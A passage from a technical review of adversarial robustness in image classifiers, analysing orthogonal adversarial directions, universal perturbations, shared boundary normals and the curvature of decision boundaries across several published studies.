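The main experiments used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. The search stopped after finding 50 orthogonal adversarial directions for each image, a limit the researchers set rather than an estimate of the total. The lengths increased slowly, with most of the growth in the first few directions. The changes were still hard to see at the 50th direction for the ordinary network, but became noticeable at around the 20th for the adversarially trained one.

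The next table gives the remaining accuracy when an attacker may use only one numbered direction, up to a given l2 length.

| Budget | Ordinary, 1st | Ordinary, 2nd | Ordinary, 5th | Ordinary, 10th | Adv. trained, 1st | Adv. trained, 2nd | Adv. trained, 5th | Adv. trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 62.9% | 79.1% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
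| 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 84.5% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 54.5% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 17.3% |

The percentages are the results on the 100 images multiplied by each network's accuracy on unperturbed images. An accuracy of 51.4% for the ordinary network therefore means that 54 of the 100 images had a first direction longer than 0.1. Only 11 images had a tenth direction longer than 0.25, so for at least 43 images the tenth direction was less than 2.5 times as long as the first. By the same reasoning, the adversarially trained network had at least 21 images for which the tenth direction was less than twice as long as the first.

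Paiton and colleagues also measured how far away the boundary is between adversarial directions. In subspaces spanned by the first few adversarial directions, and then by more of them, they drew 100 random directions and searched along each for the boundary. The distance usually changed smoothly from one adversarial direction to the next, although in some cases the boundary was much farther away between two of them than along either. They recorded a distance only when the boundary lay within the permitted pixel range, which it did along at least 40% of the random directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. The measured distances therefore leave out many directions, along which there may be no misclassified image in the permitted range.

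Some changes of label at these lengths are not clear mistakes. With the adversarially trained network, one image of a ship could pass for a car at first glance after a perturbation of length 1.12, while an image of a horse was still obviously a horse after a perturbation of length 1.2.

The researchers used two ResNet-50 networks from a software library released in 2019 and two larger WideResNet-70 networks released in 2020, all several years older than the study. Each design had one ordinary and one adversarially trained version. The two designs gave similar results, and the training method made a much larger difference. Fooling the adversarially trained WideResNet required longer perturbations than fooling the adversarially trained ResNet. The experiments don't show whether the pattern holds for newer networks.

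### Why the two counts differ

For a flat boundary between two classes, the greedy search would stop after one direction. The shortest perturbation points straight at the boundary, so every direction orthogonal to it runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. The gradient-aligned method finds (ε/r)² directions because it gives each of its vectors an equal component toward the boundary. With a budget of ε = 5r, the gradient-aligned method returns 25 directions and the greedy search returns one for the same network and image.

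Tramèr and colleagues tried a greedy method in 2017. They approximated the loss with a quadratic function, found the best perturbation, and then looked for the best one orthogonal to it. On a fully connected MNIST network with smooth units, they found an average of 1.00 adversarial directions per image. The first perturbation was almost parallel to the gradient, and the best perturbation orthogonal to it did not change the label, as would be expected if the boundary were nearly flat.

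They also searched the linear region around each image for errors one after another, each orthogonal to the earlier ones. This method found 2.58 directions on average and 47 for the most vulnerable image. It did not require each perturbation to be the shortest possible, so an early one could leave part of the useful direction for later ones.

Having ten classes does not explain the 50 directions on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine score differences between the current label and the other classes. Without pixel limits, each step of an exact greedy search uses up at least one dimension of the space spanned by the weight vectors of these differences, so the search ends after at most nine directions. An inexact search can continue longer. For example, if its first direction is 10° away from the perpendicular to a flat boundary, an orthogonal direction can still reach that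 boundary, but only at 5.8r or more. Most of the later directions in the CIFAR-10 experiment reached a boundary at a much shorter distance.

Suppose that, in two dimensions, the boundary's nearest point to the image is at distance 1 along one axis, and the boundary crosses the other axis at distance 1.5. A straight line between these points would pass within 0.83 of the image, closer than the supposed nearest point. The boundary must therefore bulge outwards or turn a corner between the axes. Some corners occur where the boundaries with different classes meet, and the perturbations for a single image often led to several different wrong labels. The 50 directions are evidence that the boundary wraps partly around the image, whereas a flat boundary can produce a large gradient-aligned count. Paiton and colleagues' direct measurements of curvature are also relevant.

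### Clipping and the weaker results on MNIST

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues constructed orthogonal vectors and then clipped the perturbed images to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Paiton and colleagues object that clipping changes the directions of the vectors. They applied that method to 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of vectors was exactly orthogonal after clipping.

Clipping can reduce the angle between orthogonal perturbations. For example, in an image with two black pixels, the perturbations (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.2) start out orthogonal. A black pixel cannot become darker, so clipping turns the second one into (0.1, 0), and the angle falls from 90° to 27°. The effect is weaker with many pixels but still substantial. On an entirely black image, two independent random perturbations would be about 71° apart after clipping. MNIST is a particularly bad dataset for this method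 because most of its pixels are fully black or fully white.

The objection is serious because the lemma's limit depends on right angles, although exact orthogonality is a strict test that even an angle of 89.9° fails. Vectors at angles below 90° to each other can all point well towards the boundary, so more of them may cross it than (ε/r)² allows. The clipped vectors may still be linearly independent, but this would mean little, because even a tiny ball of errors contains d linearly independent perturbations. The average of 44.28 is therefore not a reliable count of orthogonal directions. Clipping does not affect the lemma itself, and it probably matters less for the ImageNet counts, since the budgets there were small and fewer pixels in photographs lie at the limits.

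When the search enforced both the pixel limits and orthogonality, MNIST gave much weaker results than CIFAR-10. Paiton and colleagues tested 500 images and found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of them. The perturbations also grew longer more quickly from one direction to the next. At a budget of 2, the first direction reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 98.6% to 1.8%, but the fifth left it at 83.5% and the tenth at 93.6%. At a budget of 4, the tenth direction still left accuracy at 32.7%.

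Even these figures may be too favourable to the attacker. Accuracy at a fixed budget should never fall from one direction to the next, because each new direction should be at least as long as the last. But at a budget of 4, it fell from 37.5% for the ninth direction to 32.7% for the tenth, probably because the later columns leave out images for which the search found too few directions.

The researchers attribute the difficulty to the pixel limits. Most of the MNIST errors they found lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the edge of the permitted pixel range. In six-dimensional subspaces of the ordinary network, 90% of random directions reached the boundary only outside that range.

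### What remains of the pockets

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. Paiton and colleagues say their results contradict the idea that adversarial examples are isolated. The stronger evidence for this comes from random directions between the 50 adversarial ones, because the 50 alone could each lead to a separate small pocket. A random line through a 50-dimensional space would almost never hit a tiny pocket, yet in the CIFAR-10 subspaces a large share of such lines met the boundary within the pixel range. The evidence for broad regions is weaker on MNIST, where far fewer lines did so.

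An input can have many orthogonal adversarial directions even if random noise rarely causes an error. If a flat boundary lies at distance r from an MNIST image, perturbations of length 5r can cross it along 25 orthogonal directions, but the errors beyond it fill almost none of the space within 5r of the image.

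## Adversarial directions shared by many inputs

An input can have many independent adversarial directions without sharing any of them with other inputs. In a linear classifier with C classes, the boundary normals (directions perpendicular to the boundary) lie in a space of at most C − 1 dimensions, but a network's normals could in principle span the whole input space.

### One perturbation for a whole dataset

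In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single vector v that changes a network's label for most images. They called v universal if its norm was at most ξ and it changed the label of at least a chosen share of images.

Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one by one. If v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra step that takes the image, already shifted by v, across the boundary, and adds this step to v. If v is now longer than ξ, the algorithm projects it back to the permitted size. It repeats the pass until v changes the label of enough images. The procedure doesn't guarantee that v is the smallest universal perturbation, and a different order of images produces a different v.

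The researchers used 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested v on the 50,000 validation images. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, the limits on the size of v were 2,000 in l2 and 10 in l-infinity, each about 4% of an average image's norm. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

| Network | Fooling rate, l2 | Fooling rate, l-infinity |
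|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The fooling rates on the training images were almost the same as on the validation set, so v had not merely fitted the training images. A perturbation computed from 500 training images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

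With two equally common classes and a flat boundary, a single vector can make a classifier mislabel only half the inputs, because it pushes one class towards the boundary and the other away from it. With many classes, a vector that pushes images into one class's region can make the classifier mislabel nearly every image outside that class. GoogLeNet's errors are consistent with this explanation, since most of the perturbed images received one of a few "dominant" labels.

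Universal perturbations are hard to see, but they are much longer than the smallest perturbation for a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the square-root law for random directions to estimate that random noise needs an l2 length of about 20,000 to fool CaffeNet on a typical image. For about 150,000 input dimensions, this implies that the smallest perturbation has a length of about 50. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is therefore a tenth as long as the random noise and about 40 times as long as the smallest perturbation.

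### The singular values of boundary normals

The smallest l2 perturbation that moves an image to a smooth decision boundary is normal to the boundary at the point it reaches. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed these perturbations for many validation images, scaled each to length 1 and used them as the columns of a matrix.

The singular values of such a matrix measure how much the normals share directions. Only one is nonzero if all n normals are the same, and all n are equal if the normals are mutually orthogonal. The sum of the k largest squared singular values, divided by n, is the average share of a normal's squared length that lies in the k-dimensional subspace that maximizes this share. For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, whereas those of random unit vectors fell slowly. The normals therefore concentrate in relatively few directions, although the quick decline alone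 does not determine how many.

To test the subspace, the researchers drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. Adding it to a separate set of images fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of them, while random noise of the same length in the full space fooled it on 10%.

If every normal lay entirely within those 100 dimensions, and every boundary were flat and at a distance of 50, we would expect a rate of about 40%. This is close to the measured 38%, but probably by coincidence. The same assumptions predict almost no errors from noise in the full space, so the 10% must include many images much closer to the boundary than 50. Such images would also raise the rate within the subspace.

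Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of this argument for flat boundaries in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). Suppose every input is at distance 1 from the boundary and all normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then some vector v of length at most √(em)/δ, where e ≈ 2.718, changes the label of all but a share δ of inputs when the attacker may add or subtract it. The proof computes the average share of inputs fooled by a random v from the subspace, and at least one v must do as well as that average. For m = 100 and δ = 0.5, this bound is about 33 times the boundary distance.

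They noted that for deep networks m is usually larger than the number of classes. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.15, the bound is about 350 boundary distances, far more than the 40 or so that were enough for CaffeNet. This gap is only weak evidence against the flat model, because the upper bound may be loose.

An experiment with LeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10 gives better evidence. It used 100 training images to find shared directions along which the boundary bends towards the images. Random vectors from the span of these directions fooled nearly 85% of validation images, about as many as the original algorithm's perturbation. Random vectors from a subspace of normals fooled fewer. The explanation therefore has to include shared curvature as well as shared normals.

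There are also many shared directions. Five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, computed from different orderings of the same images, were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of at most 0.1. Training VGG-F further on images altered by ten universal perturbations reduced the fooling rate of a newly computed one from 93.7% to 76.2%, but repeating the process did not reduce it further.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found shared directions without computing any boundary normals. They used the Jacobian of a hidden layer, which is the matrix of rates at which the layer's outputs change as each pixel changes. They stacked the Jacobians for 64 images and looked for the single perturbation that would most change the layer's outputs across all of them. With an l-infinity limit of 10, the best perturbations fooled VGG-19 on 60% of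 50,000 images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%.

Layers near the input tended to give the best results, and many of the perturbations resembled patterns of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that if all these networks begin by detecting edges, adding false edges will disturb them on almost any picture. This would also help explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

### Directions that networks use to classify

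Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, proposed that networks use these same directions to classify ordinary images. For each class, they averaged the curvature of the boundary over many images and selected the directions in which it curved most. When they moved an image along one of these directions, the class score changed in nearly the same way for every starting image. On CIFAR-10, for example, adding a faint diamond pattern raised the "frog" score of almost any picture. Jetley and colleagues think this explains the dominant labels, since a direction tied to one class moves many images into that class.

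They then tested how much a network relies on these directions by projecting images onto chosen subspaces, which removes every other component. In many cases, relatively few strongly curved directions were enough to recover most of the network's accuracy. The flattest directions were much less useful.

A simpler method gave the same pattern. The researchers collected DeepFool perturbations for many images and computed their singular vectors. Accuracy rose quickly when they restored the images' components along these vectors, starting with the largest singular values. When they kept only the components with small singular values, accuracy was poor until they had restored many more directions. DeepFool also needed much longer perturbations when they confined it to subspaces of little use for classification.

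Removing vulnerable directions should therefore reduce accuracy. To test this on ImageNet, the researchers shrank 2,000 images and enlarged them again, which discards fine detail, before passing them to AlexNet. They made the perturbations for AlexNet without this step and then scaled them by various factors.

| Pixels per side after shrinking | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, original length | Fooling rate, 5 times the length | Fooling rate, 10 times the length |
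|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking appears to help a lot at the original length, but most of the benefit disappears when the perturbations are longer. The original perturbations had an average length of 64, compared with about 27,000 for the images, and even the longest perturbations were only about 2.4% of an image's length. An attacker who accounts for the shrinking can also compute new perturbations for the remaining directions.

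Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing these directions cannot improve robustness without reducing accuracy. Their results support this for directions that a network ignores entirely. But on MNIST and CIFAR, the subspaces that were easiest to attack also contained most of the images' norm, so removing them removes much of the picture. A person would presumably also find the remainder hard to recognise.

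A network could also keep using a direction but respond to it less steeply. Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was much harder to fool than the ordinary one, and its accuracy on clean images was only 4.5 percentage points lower.

### When a subspace works for most inputs

Dohmatob and colleagues give a condition for a subspace to be useful against many inputs at once. For a two-class classifier with score f, let η(x) be the gradient of f at x, scaled to length 1. A subspace V is adversarially (α, δ)-viable if the projection of η(x) onto V has length at least α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs under attack.

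For a random k-dimensional subspace, α is about √(k/d). An attacker can do better by computing the matrix η(x)η(x)ᵀ for many inputs, averaging these matrices and taking the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues. The sum s of those eigenvalues is the average squared length of the projection of η(x) onto their span. For any α below √s, the share of inputs that fail the condition is at most

(1 − s)/(1 − α²).

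To see why, let p be the share of inputs whose projection is shorter than α. The squared length is below α² for these inputs and at most 1 for the rest. The average s is therefore at most pα² + (1 − p), and solving for p gives the bound.

With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the bound is 0.1/0.75, or about 13%. So for at least 87% of inputs, the gradient's projection onto V has at least half the gradient's length. If the boundary is flat, an attack confined to V needs a perturbation at most twice as long as the smallest one for these inputs. A random subspace would need about a quarter of all dimensions to capture half the gradient's length on a typical input. The guarantee weakens quickly as α increases. With α = 0.9, up to 53% of inputs may have a projection shorter than the required 90% of the gradient's length.

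Dohmatob and colleagues call the averaged matrix a covariance matrix, which normally means subtracting the mean gradient first. The bound remains true after this subtraction but can become useless. In a linear classifier all gradients are equal, so s = 1 without the subtraction. Subtracting the mean makes the covariance zero and s = 0, even though a single direction is adversarial for every input.

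In the experiments, which included a LeNet trained to separate MNIST zeros from eights, the largest eigenvalue was far above the others, and its eigenvector worked well as a single shared direction on new inputs. With only two classes there is one score to lower, so the gradients probably align more closely than they would on ImageNet. A viable subspace V is also weaker than a universal perturbation, because the attacker may choose a different vector in V for each input.

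### Universal perturbations without shared normals

Universal perturbations can exist even when the normals share no low-dimensional subspace. Dohmatob and colleagues prove this for inputs spread uniformly over a compact (closed and bounded) decision region. Their simplest case is a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If every input moves by the same vector of length ε, only those that start in the overlap between the ball and a shifted copy of it stay inside. This overlap fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4), so it contains at most a fraction (1 − ε²/4)^(d/2) of the inputs.

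For d = 784 and ε = 0.2, the perturbation moves at least 98% of inputs out of the ball, whichever direction it points. Most inputs in a high-dimensional ball lie close to its surface, so their length is near 1 and the perturbation is about a fifth as long as a typical input. For a compact region of any other shape, the theorem guarantees that some direction moves about as large a share of inputs out of the region, if ε is twice as large relative to the radius of a ball with the same volume.

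Universal perturbations can exist even when the normals share no low-dimensional subspace. A ball is an example, because its normals point in every direction. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats the usual reading that universal perturbations suggest such a subspace, but this inference does not hold in general.

The ball is a poor model of the ImageNet results, however. Half the inputs in the ball lie within 0.0009 of the surface, so a perturbation of length 0.2 is more than 200 times their distance to the boundary, and a random vector of that length works just as well. CaffeNet's universal perturbation was far more effective than random noise of the same length. That difference requires the boundaries near different images to have something in common. Real images are also not spread uniformly over a decision region.

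### How training can produce shared directions

Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) that training can create a shared adversarial direction even when a more robust network exists. They studied two-layer ReLU networks on data that form k well-separated clusters, with nearly orthogonal centres at distance √d from the origin, where d is the input dimension. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent idealised to have infinitely small steps, leads to networks that classify new data well but that a small perturbation can fool. This perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so it works for different inputs and different trained networks.

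In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) identified a mechanism by proving, for a similar setting, that each hidden unit learns roughly an average of several cluster centres instead of specialising in one.

A simplified linear score shows how averaging over clusters makes a network less robust. Its weight vector w is the sum of the positive clusters' centres minus the sum of the negative clusters' centres. An input near a positive centre has a score of about d, and w has length √(kd), so moving a distance of about √(d/k) in the direction −w takes an input from any positive cluster to the boundary. A network with a separate unit for each cluster can withstand perturbations whose length is of order √d. With 100 clusters, averaging therefore makes the perturbation needed to fool the network roughly ten times smaller.

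Li and colleagues also proved that a network trained to identify the individual clusters reaches the larger radius. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, finer labels also made networks more robust. The proofs cover only two-layer networks and artificial clusters, so they suggest but don't establish a cause of shared directions in large image classifiers.

### The rank of a single perturbation

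Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that adversarial perturbations are inherently "low-rank". Researchers use such terms for three different properties, each with its own test:

| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| One input has few relevant directions | The dimension of the space spanned by the gradients of the class scores at that input |
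| A dataset has few relevant directions | The singular values of a matrix with one input's perturbation in each column |
| One perturbation has low rank | The singular values of that perturbation, arranged as a grid of pixels |

None of these properties implies another. In the ball example, each input has a single normal, but the normals of all inputs together span the whole space. A perturbation that changes every pixel on the diagonal of a square image and no others has full rank, even if it fools the classifier on every input, so that one direction is enough for the whole dataset. A change to a single pixel has rank 1, but if each input is vulnerable at a different pixel, covering the dataset can take as many directions as there are pixels.

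The theorem of Liu and colleagues concerns a single input x. It uses the network's linear approximation at x and considers only the class with the second-highest score. The smallest l2 perturbation is then a multiple of the difference between the gradients of the two highest scores, so it lies in the space spanned by the gradients of all C scores, which has at most C dimensions. The gradients at another input may span an entirely different space.

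The researchers point out that each gradient in a multi-step attack lies in a space of at most C dimensions. That space can change from step to step, so the steps together may span more than C dimensions. An l-infinity attack that uses only the signs of the gradient will usually leave the space at its first step.

They studied the rank of individual perturbations by treating each colour channel as a matrix of pixels and measuring how its singular values changed under two attacks, projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's search for small l2 perturbations. They used 1,000 images in each setting and tested several network designs, including a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer. About 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

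The theorem does not predict this result. It allows up to 1,000 dimensions because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but a channel of 224 by 224 pixels cannot have a rank above 224.

In a more direct test, the researchers rebuilt the Carlini–Wagner perturbations from only the largest 20% of their singular values. The rebuilt perturbations had a median l2 length of 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the originals. Dropping singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so the researchers presumably lengthened the rebuilt ones until the labels changed again.

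In a large square matrix of independent Gaussian noise, the top 20% of singular values hold about 54% of the squared length. If the boundary were flat and the smallest perturbation looked like this noise, the version rebuilt from the top 20% would have to be about 37% longer than the original. The measured increase was only about 7%, so these perturbations have considerably more spatial structure than noise. But the top 20% is about 45 singular values per channel, and specifying a 224-by-224 matrix of rank 45 takes about 18,000 independent numbers, more than a third of the original 50,176.

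## The curvature of the decision boundary

Two earlier results suggest that the decision boundary is curved. Some CIFAR-10 images have 50 orthogonal adversarial perturbations of similar length, and random vectors drawn from the directions in which the boundary curves, shared across images, made good universal perturbations for LeNet. Differential geometry can measure this curvature.

### Principal curvatures

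Let F be the score of a rival class minus the score of the correct class. F is negative near the input x and zero on the boundary between the two classes. At a boundary point z, the gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the rival's region. Let n be this gradient scaled to length 1, H the Hessian of F at z (its matrix of second derivatives), and v a unit vector tangent to the boundary at z.

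A step of length s along v doesn't change F to first order, but it adds s²vᵀHv/2 to second order. To get back to F = 0, one has to move against n by a distance t for which t‖∇F‖ equals this amount. The boundary therefore departs from its tangent plane by κs²/2, where

κ = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖.

κ is the curvature of the boundary in direction v, and 1/|κ| is the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in that direction. Since F is the rival class's score minus the correct class's score, a positive κ means that the boundary wraps around the input, and a negative κ means that the error region bulges towards it.

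The shape operator gives the curvature of the boundary in every tangent direction. It is the matrix PHP/‖∇F‖, where P = I − nnᵀ removes the component along n. On the tangent plane, its d − 1 eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, and its eigenvectors are the orthogonal directions in which the boundary has those curvatures. The curvature in any other direction is a weighted average of the principal curvatures. The expected curvature in a random tangent direction is their unweighted average, the mean curvature.

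At the boundary point nearest to x, no curvature can exceed 1/r, where r is the boundary distance, because a more tightly curved boundary would cut into the ball of radius r around x, which contains no errors.

### Three boundaries at the same distance

The table compares three boundaries that all lie at distance r from x. The first is flat. The second is a sphere centred on x, so every principal curvature is 1/r. The third is a sphere of radius r centred 2r away from x, with the errors inside it, so every principal curvature is −1/r. For each boundary, the table gives the distance from x along a ray at an angle θ to the direction of the nearest point. All points on the second boundary are equally near, so θ can be measured from any direction.

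| Angle θ | Flat boundary | Sphere around the input | Ball of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | r | r | r |
| 20° | 1.06r | r | 1.15r |
| 30° | 1.15r | r | 1.73r |
| 60° | 2r | r | never |
| 90° | never | r | never |

The values in the flat column are r/cos θ. In the last column, the ray passes the centre of the ball at a distance of 2r sin θ, so it hits the ball only if sin θ ≤ 1/2, or θ ≤ 30°.

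The lemma about orthogonal directions uses these angles to limit the number of orthogonal adversarial directions. With 784 dimensions and a budget of 5r, the limit is 784 for the sphere, 25 for the flat boundary and one for the ball. Every direction into the ball has an inner product of at least cos 30° ≈ 0.87 with the direction of the nearest point, so the lemma allows at most 1/0.87² ≈ 1.3 orthogonal directions, even with a larger budget.

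Curvature also limits the accuracy of a linear estimate. The tangent plane at the nearest point gives a distance of 1.15r at 30°. This estimate is exact for the flat boundary, 15% too long for the sphere, and a third too short for the ball.

An attacker usually doesn't know the nearest boundary point and linearises F at x instead, which gives an estimated distance of |F(x)|/‖∇F(x)‖. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how nonlinear F is between x and the boundary, and F can be nonlinear even when the boundary is flat. If F is the cube of a linear function, for example, the estimate is only a third of the true distance. If F(y) = ‖y − x‖² − r², the boundary is the sphere of radius r around x and the gradient at x is zero, so the estimate is undefined.

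### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

In a ReLU network the Hessian is zero wherever it exists, because the network is linear within each region. The boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and all the bending happens at the creases. Researchers get round this in two ways. One is to compare gradients a finite distance apart, which measures bending on that scale. The other is to train networks with smooth activations. Paiton and colleagues used ELU, which replaces the flat half of the ReLU with an exponential curve, and found little effect on accuracy. (Strictly, the second derivative of ELU jumps at zero, but inputs almost never put a unit exactly there.)

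In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, at the points reached by minimal perturbations of 1,000 validation images. The large majority of the curvatures were close to zero. The boundary was clearly curved in a few directions, some positively and some negatively, and the negative curvature outweighed the positive.

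This pattern explains why random slices through the boundary look straight. Suppose that 30 of the 3,071 principal curvatures are −1/r and the rest are zero. A random direction along the boundary then has an expected curvature of about −0.01/r, which in magnitude is the curvature of a circle of radius 100r. At a sideways distance of 5r, such a slice is only r/8 from the tangent plane.

The strongly curved directions also recur from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions for 100 training images and extracted the ones they shared. Near 1,000 unseen images, the boundary curved far more along the leading shared directions than along random ones. The leading directions look like small, localised edge patterns when displayed as images.

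The 200 most important shared directions span 6.5% of the 3,072 dimensions, so a random vector should have about 0.25 of its length in that subspace. The measured figures were:

| Vector | Share of length, LeNet | Share of length, NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The subspace accounts for roughly 40% of the squared length of an adversarial perturbation, but about 1% of the squared length of the difference between two images. Noise confined to the subspace also caused many more errors in LeNet than noise orthogonal to it. The network is therefore most sensitive in the directions where its boundary bends most, although this correlation doesn't show that the bending causes the sensitivity.

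The excess of negative curvature led to a test for adversarial examples. Near an ordinary image, the mean curvature is usually negative. A minimally perturbed image lies just across the same surface, and its current label is the wrong one. Seen from that side, the surface curves the other way, so the mean curvature is positive. The sign classified 97% of original and 96% of perturbed images correctly for LeNet, and 94% and 93% for NiN. (The table with these results prints the two signs the wrong way round, in conflict with the text and the algorithm.)

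On ImageNet, an approximate version of the test that averaged over random directions reached more than 95% accuracy for GoogLeNet. It also recovered the original label of 92% of perturbed images for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19. Accuracy fell when the researchers made the perturbations two or five times longer, as expected of a test that relies on local geometry. The perturbations came from DeepFool, which is not designed to evade a detector, so the results are weak evidence of how well the test would work against an attacker who knows about it.

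### Why shared curvature helps universal perturbations

If the boundary is at distance r from the input and curves around it with radius R, even a step parallel to the tangent plane crosses it, after a distance of √(2Rr − r²). With R = 5r, this is 3r. The same is true of every direction in the tangent plane along which the boundary curves this way.

In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They set the boundary distance to 1 and assumed that, for almost every input, the boundary has a curvature of at least κ along most directions of one m-dimensional subspace. Up to constant factors, a single vector of length

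1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

then changes the label of most inputs. The second term is the sideways distance just described. The first allows for random vectors that lean away from the boundary, and it shrinks as m grows. In the flat model, the bound grows in proportion to √m, so a larger shared subspace makes the guarantee weaker. With shared curvature, a larger subspace makes it stronger. The theorem also makes no assumption about the boundary normals.

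A long perturbation can cross the boundary even if the boundary curves only slightly. CaffeNet's universal perturbation was about 40 times as long as r, the length of the smallest perturbation for a typical image. A sideways step of 40r crosses a boundary whose radius of curvature is about 800r, if the curvature persists over that distance. Such a boundary would look flat in a picture of the image's immediate surroundings.

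To find the shared subspace for LeNet, the researchers took boundary points near 100 training images, projected the Hessian at each point onto the tangent plane there, averaged the results, and kept the leading eigenvectors. Near 1,000 validation images, the average curvature within this subspace was strongly positive as long as its dimension was small. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to do as well. It puts no condition on curvature, but its perturbations for CaffeNet and LeNet still lay along directions of strongly positive curvature.

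These directions also carry over between networks to some extent. LeNet's subspace partly overlapped with NiN's, and a direction computed for CaffeNet usually showed positive curvature in VGG-16 too. This gives a geometric explanation for why universal perturbations can transfer between networks.

The negative mean curvature near ordinary images is consistent with this account. A mean over thousands of directions can be negative even when the curvature is strongly positive in a few dozen of them, and those few are enough for a universal perturbation.

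### Adversarial subspaces and adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature within a subspace by projecting the shape operator onto it. They studied 50 CIFAR-10 test images and the first ten directions their greedy search found for each. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, both with ELU activations.

Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The curvatures were notably larger within the subspaces of adversarial directions than within random subspaces. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, more so in the adversarial subspaces than in the random ones, where the ordinary network's boundary was already fairly flat. The boundary between an image and its adversarial example was more curved than the boundary between two test images. A smaller check on WideResNet-70 networks, with ten images and eight directions,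 gave largely the same results.

For the ordinary network, the mean curvature tended to be negative in both the whole input space and the adversarial subspaces. This agrees with Fawzi and colleagues if both groups use the same sign convention. Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward towards" the input, which could mean either that the boundary wraps around the input or that it bulges toward it. Their formula doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it writes one coordinate of the boundary as a function of the others, and the sign depends on which way that coordinate's axis points.

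Another of their remarks shows that they use positive curvature in the same sense as this section. They note that the nearest boundary point can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the boundary. This limit applies to a boundary that wraps around the input, whereas a bulge towards the input can be arbitrarily sharp.

The boundary can have negative curvature and still partly surround the image, as the 50 short orthogonal directions suggested it does. Each piece of the boundary could bulge towards the image while the pieces together enclose much of it, just as a room whose walls all bow inwards still surrounds the person in it. The curvature formula describes the smooth boundary with one rival class at a time, so it misses the corners where the boundaries with two rivals meet. The published measurements don't establish how much of the enclosure comes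 from these corners.

*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimated curvature for more networks, using only the labels they output. The attack moves along the boundary within a two-dimensional plane, and Sun fitted a circle to successive boundary points. This gives the size of the curvature relative to the distance from the image, but not its sign. For ImageNet, the estimates for a standard ResNet-50 were about 3 to 20 times those for three adversarially robust versions. For CIFAR-10, the estimates for a standard WideResNet were about 3 to 80 times those for seven robust ones.

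These estimates describe the boundary much farther away than the nearest error. The CIFAR-10 measurements begin at an l2 distance of 1, while Paiton and colleagues could fool an ordinary network on every test image within a distance of 0.5. Among the robust networks, the link Sun reports between lower curvature and higher robustness holds only loosely. Of the three networks trained for l2 robustness, the most robust had a more curved boundary than the second most robust at every distance measured.

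### The dispute over earlier formulas

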